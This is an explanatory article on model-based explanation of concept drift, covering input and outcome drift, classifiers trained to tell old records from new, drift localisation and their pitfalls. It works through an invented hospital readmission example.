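# Model-based explanations of concept drift: finding out why a deployed model's behaviour changed

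## What concept drift is and what an explanation of it should say

Concept drift is a change over time in the probability distribution that produces a machine-learning model's data. An organisation trains a model on past records, but later records may differ because patients, customers, machines or sensors have changed. The model may then make more mistakes than it made in testing. Monitoring software can raise an alarm, but an alarm shows only that something changed. Drift explanation is the attempt to find out what changed. In the model-based form, analysts train a second model to tell old data from new, then examine it to learn where they differ.

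The *deployed model* is the model in use, whose behaviour or accuracy is in question. It takes in *features*, which are recorded facts about a case, such as a patient's age, and predicts an *outcome*, such as whether the patient will soon be back in hospital. Statisticians write $X$ for the features and $Y$ for the outcome. The *data distribution* $P(X,Y)$ gives the probability of every combination of features and outcome, so it describes both how common each kind of case is and how often each outcome goes with it.

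### The hospital example

In this invented example, a hospital uses a model to predict readmission from two yes/no features: whether the patient is over 65 and whether the admission was an emergency. These features divide patients into four groups. The table compares invented figures for 1,000 patients from before some change and 1,000 from after it.

| Group | Patients before | Patients after | Error rate before | Error rate after |
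|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, planned | 400 | 400 | 5% | 15% |
| Younger, emergency | 100 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| Older, planned | 400 | 200 | 10% | 10% |
| Older, emergency | 100 | 300 | 30% | 30% |

Before the change, the model gets 20 + 10 + 40 + 30 = 100 patients wrong, an error of 10 percent. Afterwards it gets 60 + 10 + 20 + 90 = 180 wrong, or 18 percent. A manager who watches only the total sees that the error has nearly doubled, but not that two unconnected things happened. Older emergency patients, always the hardest group for this model, tripled in number but did not become harder to predict. Younger planned patients did not change in number, but the model is now wrong about them three times as often.

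### Input drift and outcome drift

Webb, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Concept Drift*, define a concept as the joint distribution $P(X,Y)$. Drift between two times $t$ and $u$ then means

$$P_t(X,Y) \neq P_u(X,Y).$$

The joint distribution is a product, $P_t(X,Y) = P_t(X)\,P_t(Y \mid X)$, and *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) classifies drift by which factor changes. *Input drift* is a change in how often each kind of input occurs, $P_t(X) \neq P_u(X)$. *Outcome drift* is a change in how likely each outcome is for a given input, $P_t(Y \mid X) \neq P_u(Y \mid X)$. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives a medical example of outcome drift, a change in the probability of a disease given the same symptoms. Either kind can occur alone, but Lu and colleagues note that they often occur together in practice.

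Both kinds of drift occur in the hospital example. The patient counts show the input drift, with older emergency patients rising from 10 to 30 percent of the total and older planned patients falling from 40 to 20 percent. We can infer the outcome drift from the error rates. The model uses only two features, so it gives every younger planned patient the same answer, and its error rate in that group is the share of patients who had the other outcome. If that share rises from 5 to 15 percent while the answer stays the same, $P(Y \mid X)$ must have changed for this group. By the same reasoning, it did not change for the other three groups.

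In the literature, input drift is also called virtual drift, data drift or covariate shift, and outcome drift is also called real drift or concept shift. Some writers, including Pelosi, Cacciagrano and Piangerelli (2025) in *Explainability and Interpretability in Concept and Data Drift*, use "concept drift" only for outcome drift, so a finding of "no concept drift" may not rule out input drift. From here on, "concept drift" and "drift" cover both kinds.

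Methods of model-based explanation rest on a second way of defining drift, which treats the time of observation as a random quantity $T$ recorded with each case. *One or two things we know about concept drift* (2024), a survey, defines a process as drifting if two observation times drawn at random have a nonzero probability of having different distributions. (This excludes changes so brief that no observation would ever fall within them.) Equivalently, drift is present exactly when $X$ and $T$ are statistically dependent, or $(X,Y)$ and $T$ if the records include outcomes. Outcome drift is dependence between $Y$ and $T$ given $X$. Put less formally, there is drift if a record carries some information about its own date. Among the hospital's 2,000 records, an older emergency patient is more likely to come from the later period. A younger planned patient's record gives information about the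 period only when the outcome is included.

### Why a fixed model behaves differently

It is common to speak of a model that "decays" or "gets worse". For most deployed models this is the wrong picture. A model that nobody updates is a fixed function $f$: the same input gets the same output in March and in October. Its error at time $t$ is

$$\mathrm{Err}_t = \sum_x P_t(X=x)\; P_t\big(Y \neq f(x) \mid X=x\big),$$

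and $f$ carries no time index. Only the two probabilities can move. So if the outputs of a fixed model shift, its inputs have shifted, and if its error shifts, then the inputs, the outcomes or both have. The error can rise while the inputs stay exactly as they were. In simulated data streams, *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) found that a change in how the outcome arises can lower accuracy with no change in the distribution of the features.

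All this assumes that the function is fixed, and it may not be. Someone may have updated the model, or something may have broken in the software around it. In August and early September 2025, users of Claude, a family of language models, complained of worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three infrastructure bugs. In the spring of 2026, users also complained about Claude Code, the same company's programming tool. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), three unrelated changes to the product caused the problems, and the model's weights, the learned numbers that define its function, had not changed. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so users described very different symptoms, which from outside looks much like drift.

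Comparing old and new data can reveal a fault only if the fault affects the recorded data. If the hospital's admissions software starts to record transfers from other wards as emergencies, the recorded features will change even though the patients are the same, and the fault will appear as input drift. A fault between the model and the screen that displays its answer leaves the recorded features unchanged, so comparing them won't reveal it. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, an easy check is to run saved cases through the whole system again. If the answers differ from the stored ones, the system has changed, and the search for the cause should start there.

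If the system has not changed, the type of drift can suggest a remedy. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) recommends retraining after outcome drift, and reweighting or recalibration after input drift. In Oda's experiments, retraining raised accuracy from 0.604 to 0.862 on STAGGER, an artificial data stream in which the rule that assigns the outcomes changes halfway. On a stream with input drift alone, retraining used 2,000 labelled cases and raised accuracy by only 0.002.

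This is a sensible default, but the type of drift is not enough to decide what to do. Lu and colleagues write that input drift leaves the decision boundary alone, meaning the boundary between inputs that should get one answer and those that should get the other. That is true of the boundary one would draw with perfect knowledge of $P(Y \mid X)$. But real models have limited flexibility, and the position of a straight line fitted to a curved boundary depends on where most of the cases are. *One or two things we know about concept drift* cites proofs that, for models of limited flexibility, there is always some pure input drift that moves the boundary of the best available model, and some outcome drift that changes neither that boundary nor that model's error. In the hospital example, outcome drift does raise the error, but the old answer for younger planned patients is still right 85 percent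 of the time, so a model retrained on the same two features would give the same answer and make the same mistakes. The hospital needs another feature, or needs to know what happened to these patients.

### Four questions about a drift

*Detection* means finding out whether drift has occurred, and when. Most detectors monitor either the deployed model's errors or its inputs, and Oda argues that neither kind can identify the type of drift. A detector that monitors errors would react to the hospital's rise from 10 to 18 percent, but it would react the same way if input drift alone had caused the rise. A detector that monitors inputs would respond to the older patients but not to the younger planned ones, whose number stayed at 400. In Oda's tests, an input-based detector caught the pure input drift within 1,000 cases but missed every pure outcome drift.

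*Quantification* asks how much changed. Webb and colleagues use the total variation distance,

$$\sigma_{t,u}(Z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{z} \lvert P_t(z) - P_u(z) \rvert ,$$

where $Z$ may be all the features or any selection of them. It runs from 0, no change, to 1, no overlap. For the hospital's inputs it is ½(0 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, so a fifth of the patients would have to switch groups to restore the old mix. For outcome drift Webb and colleagues take the distance between the old and new outcome probabilities within each group and average it, weighting each group by its mean share of the cases over the two periods. Only younger planned patients contribute, and the result is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. It would be a mistake to conclude that the input drift did five times the harm. These numbers measure how far the distributions moved; what each movement did to the error is a separate calculation.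 Webb and colleagues also prove that the distance can only grow as one adds features. With many features it tends to sit near 1 whatever has happened, simply because small differences pile up.

*Localisation* means finding which cases, or which regions of the space of possible inputs, drift affects. It needs more data than detection does. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) reports simulations with five categories of case, two of which drifted. With 500 cases in each period, the statistical test detected the drift decisively, but the method identified exactly the right two categories in only 61 percent of runs. That figure rose to 83 percent with 1,000 cases per period and 98 percent with 5,000.

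*Explanation* means saying what changed, in terms a person can use. The drift's location is sometimes enough, but not always. If a sensor degrades, every case recorded afterwards is affected, so the correct answer to "where?" is "everywhere". The operator needs to know which sensor it is and the direction of its error. Explanation also has to be more complete than detection. As Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023) observe in *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift*, one drifting feature is enough to justify an alarm, but someone who wants to understand the drift would like to know all of them.

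No formal definition of a drift explanation exists, and *One or two things we know about concept drift* argues that none is possible, since what counts as a good explanation depends on the field and the problem. The survey welcomes many different schemes, one for every use. That is fair, but it makes it easy to call almost any chart an explanation. The hospital example suggests a stricter standard. A useful explanation of its drift would read roughly as follows. Half the patients are still over 65, but the share of emergencies among them has risen from 20 to 60 percent. Separately, the outcome now differs from the model's prediction for 15 percent of younger patients with planned admissions, up from 5 percent. This explanation names the features, the group, the direction and the amount, and it separates the input drift from the outcome drift. A list of changed features would be much less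 useful. It would include "emergency admission" but omit age, because the overall age distribution did not change, even though all the input drift occurred among the over-65s.

Even the good account doesn't explain why older people began to arrive as emergencies. Perhaps a local clinic closed, but neither of the two features in the data records that, so the hospital would have to look elsewhere to find out. Some researchers do want explanations to identify causes. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) defines an explanation as a set of features that, if controlled, would reverse the drift, which is a much stronger requirement than describing a difference.

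### Where the idea came from

The idea of turning a question about change into a prediction problem is older than the phrase "model-based drift explanation". In *Change-Point Detection with Supervised Learning and Feature Selection* (2007), Eruhimov, Martyanov and colleagues built on 2006 work by Li, Runger and Tuv and trained a model to predict the time of a measurement from its values. The model should succeed only if something has changed over time, and the features it relies on are then the ones that changed. They tested this on simulated factory data with 250 features and a change after every 1,000 batches. A standard control chart on all 250 features did not reveal the changes, but they were obvious on the features the model had selected.

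A year later, in *Unsupervised Change Analysis Using Supervised Learning*, Hido, Idé and colleagues named the task "change analysis" to distinguish it from change detection. They labelled one data set +1 and the other −1, trained a classifier to separate them, and took the explanation from the classifier. In one test, they compared emails from the energy company Enron in the third and fourth quarters of 2001. A decision tree, which classifies by a sequence of simple questions, assigned 64 percent of the messages to the right quarter, and the first word it checked for was "position". Enron went bankrupt at the end of that year. Hido and colleagues connect the word with employees about to lose their jobs, but this is their interpretation, since the tree contains only word counts.

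In 2017, Webb and colleagues used measures from *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) to draw "concept drift maps", which plot the size of the drift for single features and for combinations of features. In electricity data from south-east Australia, the map shows a sudden jump on 2 May 1997, the day a trial national market opened. Three of the five features account for most of it: the price in Victoria, the demand there, and the power transferred between states. All three had been constant in the data until then. In flight records, departure time changed most from one day to the next, but airports and flight lengths changed most from one week to the next, so which features drifted depends on the periods being compared.

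Describing drift by feature works when the features mean something to the reader, but it is of little use for images, where a feature is the brightness of one pixel. Hinder and Hammer (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Concept Drift*, therefore explained drift through examples. Their method looks for cases that are both common and typical of one period, and pairs each with a similar case from another period. The second case serves as a *counterfactual*, a version of a case altered just enough for a model to classify it differently. A person can compare the two cases to see what the drift changed.

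Hinder and colleagues (2023) introduced a general framework that separates two steps earlier methods had combined. It first trains a model of how the data depend on time, then explains that model with any suitable technique, such as a feature ranking, a set of counterfactuals or a decision tree small enough to read. This made many existing methods for explaining ordinary models usable for drift. Progress since then has been modest. *Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals* (2025) tracks how the counterfactuals for whole groups of cases shift over time, but Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, still finds that explaining drift has received far less attention than detecting it or adapting to it. One weakness of the framework is that explaining the trained model cannot reveal any part of the change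 that the model failed to learn.

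## Training a model to tell old data from new

A *time model* predicts the date of a case from the rest of its record. With two periods, it is a classifier that labels each record "before" or "after". Hido and colleagues used this set-up for change analysis. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, credit a 2003 paper by Friedman with turning the comparison of two samples into a classification problem. According to *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), competitors on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, call the technique "adversarial validation". They use it to find features that differ between the training data and the data used to score the leaderboard.

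### Why predicting the date is enough

The equivalence between drift and statistical dependence of $X$ and $T$, which *One or two things we know about concept drift* states as a theorem for continuous time, takes only a few lines to prove for two periods. If $X$ and $T$ are independent, then

$$P(X=x,\,T=t) = P(X=x)\,P(T=t)$$

for every $x$ and $t$. Dividing both sides by $P(T=t)$ gives $P(X=x \mid T=t) = P(X=x)$. Each period then has the same distribution as the pooled records, so there is no drift. The steps also work in reverse. In the hospital example, 300 of the 2,000 records belong to older emergency patients from the later period, a share of 0.15. Independence would require 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

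Bayes' theorem shows where the information about the drift sits:

$$P(X=x \mid T=t) = \frac{P(X=x)}{P(T=t)}\;P(T=t \mid X=x).$$

The left side is the mix of cases in each period, which the analyst wants to know. On the right, $P(X=x)$ is the share of such cases in the pooled records, and $P(T=t)$ is the share of records that come from period $t$. Both would stay the same if someone shuffled the dates among the records, so neither contains information about drift. Hinder and colleagues conclude that $P(T \mid X)$ contains all of it. A model $h(t \mid x)$ that estimates this probability has therefore learned the drift, and explaining $h$ explains the drift. Without drift, $h$ gives the same probabilities for every case.

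For the hospital, the ideal probability of "after" is 0.5 for younger patients, whether planned or emergency. It is 200/600 = 0.33 for older planned patients and 300/400 = 0.75 for older emergency patients. Because the two periods have equal numbers of records, the odds give the factor by which each group grew or shrank. A probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1, so the group tripled, and 0.33 means odds of 1 to 2, so the group halved. These probabilities do not show how large a group is, since a group that grew from one patient to three would also get 0.75. An explanation method therefore needs the records as well as the model.

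Guessing the more likely period for each of the four groups is right for 400 + 100 + 400 + 300 = 1,200 of the 2,000 patients, or 60 percent. No time model can do better on this data, because most of the records could have come from either period, so 60 percent is not the poor result it would be for an ordinary classifier. When the periods are of equal size, the highest possible accuracy is $(1+\sigma)/2$, where $\sigma$ is the total variation distance between them. For the hospital, $\sigma$ is 0.2, so the highest possible accuracy is 0.6.

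### The procedure

To put the 2023 framework of Hinder and colleagues into practice, an analyst with two periods to compare would work in this order:

1. Choose the periods, using a known event or a change point estimated by a detector.
2. Decide whether the time model gets only the features, or also the outcomes and the deployed model's predictions.
3. Train the time model on part of the records.
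4. Measure how well it dates the remaining records.
5. If it does better than chance, pass it to an explanation method together with the records.

The order matters, because an explanation method will give an answer even if one of the first four steps went wrong.

### Choosing the periods

When operators know that something happened on a certain day, such as a software update or the closure of a ward, they can split the records there. Otherwise they have to estimate the change point, and a bad estimate makes the drift look smaller than it is. Suppose the hospital's analyst places the split too late, so that half of the 1,000 "before" records actually come from after the change. Older emergency patients now make up 20 percent of the "before" records instead of 10 percent, and their ideal probability of "after" falls from 0.75 to 0.6. For older planned patients it rises from 0.33 to 0.4, and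 the best possible accuracy falls from 60 to 55 percent. The drift then looks half its real size, and it would not show up at all if both windows contained old and new records in the same proportion.

In simulations with 250 cases, *One or two things we know about concept drift* found that detection was markedly better and more reliable with the correct split than with a random one. The survey suggests two detectors for finding the split. ShapeDD slides two neighbouring windows along the data, measures the distance between them, and detects the predictable shape in which this distance rises and falls around a sudden change. The shape is lost if the change is gradual or if several changes occur close together. Kernel change-point detection instead divides the whole stretch of data into intervals that are each as uniform as possible.

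An analyst can also check afterwards whether a window straddles the change by plotting the average predicted probability of "after" against the real date. If the curve jumps in the middle of a window instead of at its edge, the split is in the wrong place. An automatic detector that tries many splits and keeps the one with the largest difference will find some difference even in stable data, so the usual significance tests, run on the same records, overstate the evidence for a change.

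Longer windows contain more cases, but they also leave more time for unrelated changes. Subtler drift requires more cases. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2026), in *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions*, tried to identify the affected images in several image streams. When the drift replaced one class of object with another, 60 images per period were enough for useful results. When it only changed the direction a fish was facing, they had to use 250, because with fewer images no method did better than chance. Short windows can also lead a method to flag categories that haven't drifted. With 500 cases per period, the method in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* flagged 2.4 categories on average, although only two had drifted. A reasonable starting point is the longest window on each side of the split that contains no other known change.

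### Choosing what the time model gets to use

A time model that gets only the features can learn only input drift. In the hospital example, it would give every younger planned patient a probability of 0.5 and miss the outcome drift in that group. Adding the outcome splits the group in two. Among the 80 younger planned patients whose outcome contradicted the deployed model's prediction, 20 came before the change and 60 after it, so the ideal probability of "after" is 0.75. Among the other 720, it is 340/720 = 0.47. The outcome adds no information about time in the other three groups. Including the outcome raises the best possible accuracy from 60 to 62 percent, and the gain is due to the outcome drift.

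Comparing accuracy with and without outcomes directly tests for outcome drift, since outcome drift means that $Y$ carries information about $T$ beyond what $X$ carries. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, applied this test to transaction data, comparing the first 60 percent with each of four later windows. In each window, between 54 and 70 percent of the 376 features had shifted significantly, and classifiers using only the features reached accuracies of 0.68 to 0.70. Adding the fraud labels raised accuracy by at most 0.01, no more than chance would produce. A fraud classifier trained on the first period also performed about as well later, and Ozechi concludes that there was no outcome drift.

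The first of these two tests could miss a large change in fraud, because only 3 to 4 percent of the transactions were fraudulent. Even if fraud had moved to entirely different kinds of transaction, few labels would have differed, and the accuracy could have risen by only a few points.

Outcomes also arrive late. If "readmitted" means readmitted within 30 days, patients discharged last week who haven't been readmitted don't have a final outcome yet. An analyst who records these patients as "not readmitted" will see a false drop in readmissions in the most recent month, whenever the analysis is run. The later window has to end early enough for all its outcomes to be known.

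If the deployed model is a fixed function of the recorded features, its predictions add no information about a record's date beyond what the features already contain. The predictions may still help a simple time model, since each one condenses many features into one number. But if a flexible time model dates records clearly better with the predictions than without them, the deployed function has probably changed, or it uses inputs that are missing from the records.

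### Measuring the time model

Given enough features, a decision tree that keeps splitting until every leaf holds one record will assign all its training records to the correct period, whether or not anything changed. This is overfitting, and an explanation of such a tree would describe noise. The tree's accuracy is high on the training records but near 50 percent on new ones. Lopez-Paz and Oquab therefore shuffle the labelled records, set some aside, train the classifier on the rest, and count how many of the held-out records it assigns to the correct period. Without drift, and with equal numbers of records from each period, the classifier has a 50 percent chance of being right on each held-out record, so its accuracy on $n$ such records varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$.

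With 100 held-out patients, the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, so the hospital's 60 percent is two standard deviations above chance, which is only suggestive. With 1,000 patients, it is 1.6 points, and 60 percent is more than six standard deviations above chance. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give a formula for the probability of detecting a real difference. If the analyst accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, a time model with a true accuracy of 60 percent will pass the test 64 percent of the time with 100 held-out cases and 99 percent of the time with 400. At 55 percent, the figure for the misplaced split, it will pass 26 percent of the time with 100 cases and 64 percent with 400. Halving the effect means the analyst needs about four times as many cases. An accuracy near 50 percent on a small sample therefore does not show that nothing changed.

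Holding out records for testing leaves fewer for training. *One or two things we know about concept drift* recommends cross-validation, in which the analyst splits the records into several parts and dates each part with a model trained on the others. Hinder and colleagues (2026) use a related method. They train many models, each on a random draw of the records, and use each model to analyse only the records left out of its draw. On their most difficult image stream, the results stopped improving after about 30 draws with a small neural network, but decision trees needed more than 300.

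Accuracy is misleading when the periods differ in size. Suppose the hospital had 9,000 records from before the change, in the old proportions, and 1,000 from after it. The ideal probability of "after" for older emergency patients would then be 300/1,200 = 0.25, well above the 0.10 expected without drift but still below one half. The best guess for every patient would be "before", and accuracy would be 90 percent with or without the drift.

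The ROC-AUC avoids this problem. For a time model, it is the probability that a randomly chosen later record gets a higher predicted probability of "after" than a randomly chosen earlier one, with ties counted as half. For the hospital, the ideal value is 0.65 with either set of records. Another option is to test the predicted probabilities directly. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) argues that, with enough data, such a test keeps all the information that an accuracy test loses by counting only right and wrong answers.

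### Choosing the kind of model

A time model can reach the best possible accuracy and still learn the wrong change. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the contributions. Without an extra term for the combination of age and emergency admission, it cannot represent a rise in emergencies only among older patients. The table shows the probabilities of "after" that it would learn from all 2,000 hospital records.

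| Group | Ideal probability | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Younger, planned | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Younger, emergency | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Older, planned | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Older, emergency | 0.75 | 0.65 |

This model predicts "after" for every emergency and "before" for everyone else, and it is right 60 percent of the time, as often as the ideal model. Its ROC-AUC is 0.63, almost as high as the ideal 0.65. Yet an explanation of the drift based on this model would be badly wrong, because the model gives the highest probability of "after" to younger emergency patients, whose number did not change. An analyst can find the mistake by comparing predictions with counts inside each group. Half of the 200 younger emergency patients come from the later period, but the model predicts 70 percent. A decision tree that splits first on emergency admission and then on age gets all four probabilities right.

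A linear model needs little data, and people can read it directly. A small decision tree is also readable and can represent combinations of features, but a slightly different sample may produce a different tree. A random forest averages many trees, which makes it more stable but unreadable, so it needs a separate explanation method. Trees and forests can also miss some kinds of drift because they split on one feature at a time. In one simulated stream in *One or two things we know about concept drift*, the drift reversed the correlation between two features but left each feature's distribution unchanged. On that stream, a drift detector performed poorly with a random forest and best with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which classifies each record as old or new based on the records most similar to it. On another stream, in which the data shifted sideways, the nearest-neighbour classifier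 was the worst of the four models tried.

Neural networks can represent almost any pattern and are the usual choice for images and text, but they generally need more data. They can be small. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a network with one hidden layer of 20 units. With 216 held-out papers, it reliably told conference papers on Bayesian methods from papers on deep learning, and making their classifiers more flexible brought no significant improvement. For images, analysts often use a large pretrained network to convert each picture into a list of numbers, then train a small time model on those numbers. The time model can use only the information that the pretrained network preserves.

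No single kind of model works best on all data, so it makes sense to train a simple one and a flexible one on the same records. If the flexible model is clearly better at telling old held-out records from new ones, the simple model has missed part of the drift. If they do equally well, it is still worth comparing the predictions with the counts group by group.

### When the change is gradual

Labelling data as "before" or "after" suits a sudden change, but if emergencies among older patients rise gradually over two years, any split is arbitrary. The model could predict the date itself, but kinds of case with very different distributions over time can have the same average date. Suppose time runs from 0 to 1. One kind of case occurs evenly throughout, and another occurs only at the very beginning and the very end, equally often at each. Both have an average date of 0.5, but their average squared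 dates are 1/3 and 1/2 respectively.

Hinder and colleagues therefore train a model to predict several powers of time at once, $T, T^2, \dots, T^d$. A decision tree trained this way puts cases with a similar history into the same leaf. Ideally, a case's other details provide no further information about its date once its leaf is known. Each leaf is then a *drift segment*, a part of the input space where cases may become more or less common over time but their distribution within the segment stays the same. The more powers the model predicts, the more precisely it can describe each segment's history. With $d = 1$ and only two possible dates, the method reduces to the before/after classifier.

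Sines and cosines of time, called Fourier terms, can replace the powers. Hinder and colleagues used Fourier terms up to the fifth degree in streams of 1,000 cases, where they altered one to five features at a random point in the middle third. They did not give the models the change point. They then measured how well each model's reliance on the features separated the altered features from the unaltered ones. When a single feature had shifted by a large fixed amount, a decision tree, a random forest and a neural network each reached an average ROC-AUC of 1.00. Lasso, a linear model with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, stayed at about 0.5, which is no better than chance.

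The team suggests that a linear model cannot learn the problem. That may be true of changes that leave a feature's average the same, but a linear model can represent a plain shift in the average. Perhaps the lasso's penalty was too strong. The same lasso did better than chance in a version of the experiment that updated the model continuously as data arrived.

The continuous version doesn't require choosing a split, but its results are harder to present. An analyst who wants a counterfactual first has to decide which of many other dates to compare the case with. For a sudden change with a known date, using two periods is easier to explain and loses little information.

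### Differences that are real but useless

Some fields in a record reveal its date. Hospital admission numbers usually increase over time, so a time model that gets them can date every record correctly. When real dates are missing, *One or two things we know about concept drift* even suggests using each case's running number instead. Software versions can also reveal the date, as can a field that staff began to fill in only last June. The sign of such a field is accuracy close to 100 percent that drops sharply when the analyst removes it. The field also masks other features, because a model that can already date every record gains no accuracy from using them. If the deployed model does not use the field, the analyst should delete it and retrain the time model. If the deployed model does use it, the change in the field reaches that model and belongs in the explanation, but the analyst should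 still retrain the time model without the field to see what else has changed.

Seasonal changes are harder to spot because they shift many features by plausible amounts. Hinder and colleagues point out that sensor readings in water networks vary with the time of day, the working week, public holidays, large sports events and the weather. Comparing January with July will reveal drift in almost any hospital. The simplest remedy is to compare the same months in different years, or to use windows that cover whole cycles. An analyst with only one usable pair of windows can run the same comparison on an earlier year when nothing went wrong. If the time model is about as accurate on that year, using the same features, the season is the likely explanation.

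Repeated observations can make an overfitted model look sound even on held-out records. Suppose many patients come back several times within one period, and the features include postcode, height and blood group. A flexible time model can learn to recognise individual patients from these features. If one of a patient's visits is in the training part and another is in the held-out part, the model will date the second correctly without having learned anything about the population. The chance calculation assumes that records are independent, but visits by the same patient are not. The analyst should hold out whole patients instead of single visits. Sensor readings taken seconds apart pose the same problem, which holding out whole blocks of time solves.

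Preparing the data separately for each period can erase drift or create it. If an analyst rescales blood-pressure readings to an average of zero within each period, a ten-point rise between the periods disappears. If the analyst fills in missing values with each period's own average, the model can identify the period from any filled-in value. Ozechi avoided both errors by fitting every preparation step on the first period and applying it unchanged to the later ones.

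## Finding the cases and regions affected

If a time model dates records better than chance, something has changed, and the model's predictions give some indication of where. Drift localisation lists the affected cases or describes the affected region. An operator can then redo only the analyses that concern the affected part and discard only the old records that no longer apply. Lu and colleagues note that some regions of the input space stay stable much longer than others, even when the data as a whole drift, so models trained on those regions remain useful there. Aguiar and Cano (2023), in *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams*, point out that a local drift can be extremely subtle and still spoil predictions in one part of the space.

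### The drift region

The *drift region* is the smallest part of the input space that an analyst has to set aside for the drift to disappear. The literature calls it the minimal drift locus. In the formal definition in *One or two things we know about concept drift*, a set $L$ of possible inputs covers the drift if two conditions hold for all times $t$ and $u$ (again ignoring changes too brief to observe):

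$$P_t(X \in A \mid X \notin L) = P_u(X \in A \mid X \notin L) \quad \text{for every set } A,$$

$$P_t(X \in L) = P_u(X \in L).$$

The first condition requires the cases outside $L$ to have the same mix at all times. The second requires $L$ to keep a constant share of the total. The drift region is the set that meets both conditions and lies inside every other set that does, ignoring differences of probability zero. In all settings of practical interest, there is exactly one such region, and it is empty only if there is no drift.

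In the hospital example, the region is all patients over 65. Without them, 500 patients remain in each period, and 80 percent of those are planned admissions. Patients over 65 make up 50 percent of the total in each period, so the second condition also holds. No smaller set works. If the analyst removes only the older emergency patients, older planned patients fall from 44 to 29 percent of the rest, and if only the older planned patients are removed, older emergency patients rise from 17 to 38 percent.

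The second condition can give a surprising result. Suppose the hospital had instead gained 200 older emergency patients and lost nobody. The other three groups would be the same size as before, but each would make up a smaller share of 1,200 patients than it did of 1,000. The drift region, as defined, would then be the entire input space. This is correct, because a distribution consists of shares, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know about the 200 extra patients.

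Drift segments, the parts of the input space inside which the mix of cases stays the same, describe the change more fully than the drift region does. With 200 extra patients there are two segments, the older emergency patients and everybody else. In the original example there are three, which are younger patients, older planned patients and older emergency patients. The over-65s together are not a segment, because the mix among them changed. An analyst who has the segments can find the drift region by keeping those whose share changes, but cannot find the segments from the region alone, because "over 65" does not show that planned admissions fell while emergencies rose.

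The region also depends on what the records contain. If they include outcomes, it also covers the younger planned patients, because their outcomes changed. The region then contains 90 percent of the hospital's patients, all except the younger emergency patients.

### How much a case reveals about its date

The drift region can also be written in terms of the time model's target, as Hinder and colleagues do in their 2026 paper:

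$$L = \{x : P(T \mid X = x) \neq P(T)\}.$$

A case belongs to the region if knowing its features changes the probability of each date. Any difference counts, however small. If a bell-shaped distribution moves slightly to one side, almost every point belongs to the region, including points where the change is far too small to matter. A graded measure is more useful, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sides of the inequality:

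$$i(x) = \sum_t P(t \mid x)\,\log_2 \frac{P(t \mid x)}{P(t)}.$$

This is the information, in bits, that a case's features give about its date. With two periods of equal size, it ranges from 0 for a case equally likely in either period to 1 for a case that could come from only one. For older emergency patients, it is $0.25 \log_2 0.5 + 0.75 \log_2 1.5 = 0.19$.

| Group | Probability of "after" | Bits per patient | Share of all information |
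|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, planned | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| Younger, emergency | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| Older, planned | 0.33 | 0.08 | 39% |
| Older, emergency | 0.75 | 0.19 | 61% |

The last column multiplies the bits per patient by the number of patients in the group. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* uses the same shares to decide which categories have drifted. Its default rule flags a category whose share exceeds $2/r$, where $r$ is the number of categories. With the hospital's four groups, the threshold is one half, so the rule flags the older emergency patients but misses the older planned patients, whose number halved. Two shares cannot both exceed one half, so with four categories the default rule can never flag both categories of a two-category drift region. The user can lower the threshold, and should do so when there are this few categories.

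With two yes/no features, an analyst can find the affected groups by comparing the number of records in each group between the two periods. Twenty such features define more than a million groups, most of them empty, so the analyst needs a method for grouping similar cases. Any method must also distinguish drift from chance variation, because even groups that haven't drifted will rarely have exactly equal counts in both periods.

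### Grouping cases without looking at their dates

One of the oldest localisation methods, from 2006, cuts the input space into boxes. Dasu, Krishnan and colleagues, in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Detecting Changes in Multi-Dimensional Data Streams*, call the result a kdq-tree. With their default settings, the procedure is:

1. Cut the space at the midpoint of the first feature, cut each half at the midpoint of the second, and continue through the features in turn.
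2. Stop cutting a box once it holds fewer than 100 records from the first window, or once its sides reach a minimum length.
3. Count the second window's records in the same boxes and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of counts.
4. Draw 500 pairs of samples from one and the same distribution, to see how large this divergence gets by chance.
5. If the real divergence is larger than 99 percent of those, compare each box with everything outside it.

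The last step uses Kulldorff's scan statistic, which epidemiologists use to find places with unusually high rates of disease. The statistic is large for a box whose share of the records has changed. To test this step, Dasu and colleagues drew 10,000 points from a two-dimensional bell-shaped distribution and another 10,000 from the same distribution with a "hole", a circle from which they removed about half the points. A map of the statistic over the boxes showed the hole clearly.

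The statistic is available only for the boxes in the tree, so the method splits up a region that crosses their borders. A box can also be too large to show a change. For a box that contains all the hospital's over-65s, the statistic is zero because their share stayed at 50 percent. The change appears only after the next cut separates planned from emergency admissions.

Data with many features causes more trouble, because the cuts are made without regard to which features matter. If 10,000 records are spread evenly, seven rounds of halving bring every box below 100 records, so with ten features, the last three are never cut. Dasu and colleagues tested the effect on detection with a stream containing 99 changes in the correlation between two features. Their method caught 97 of the changes on time when the data contained only those two features, but only 65 when they added eight features that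 never changed.

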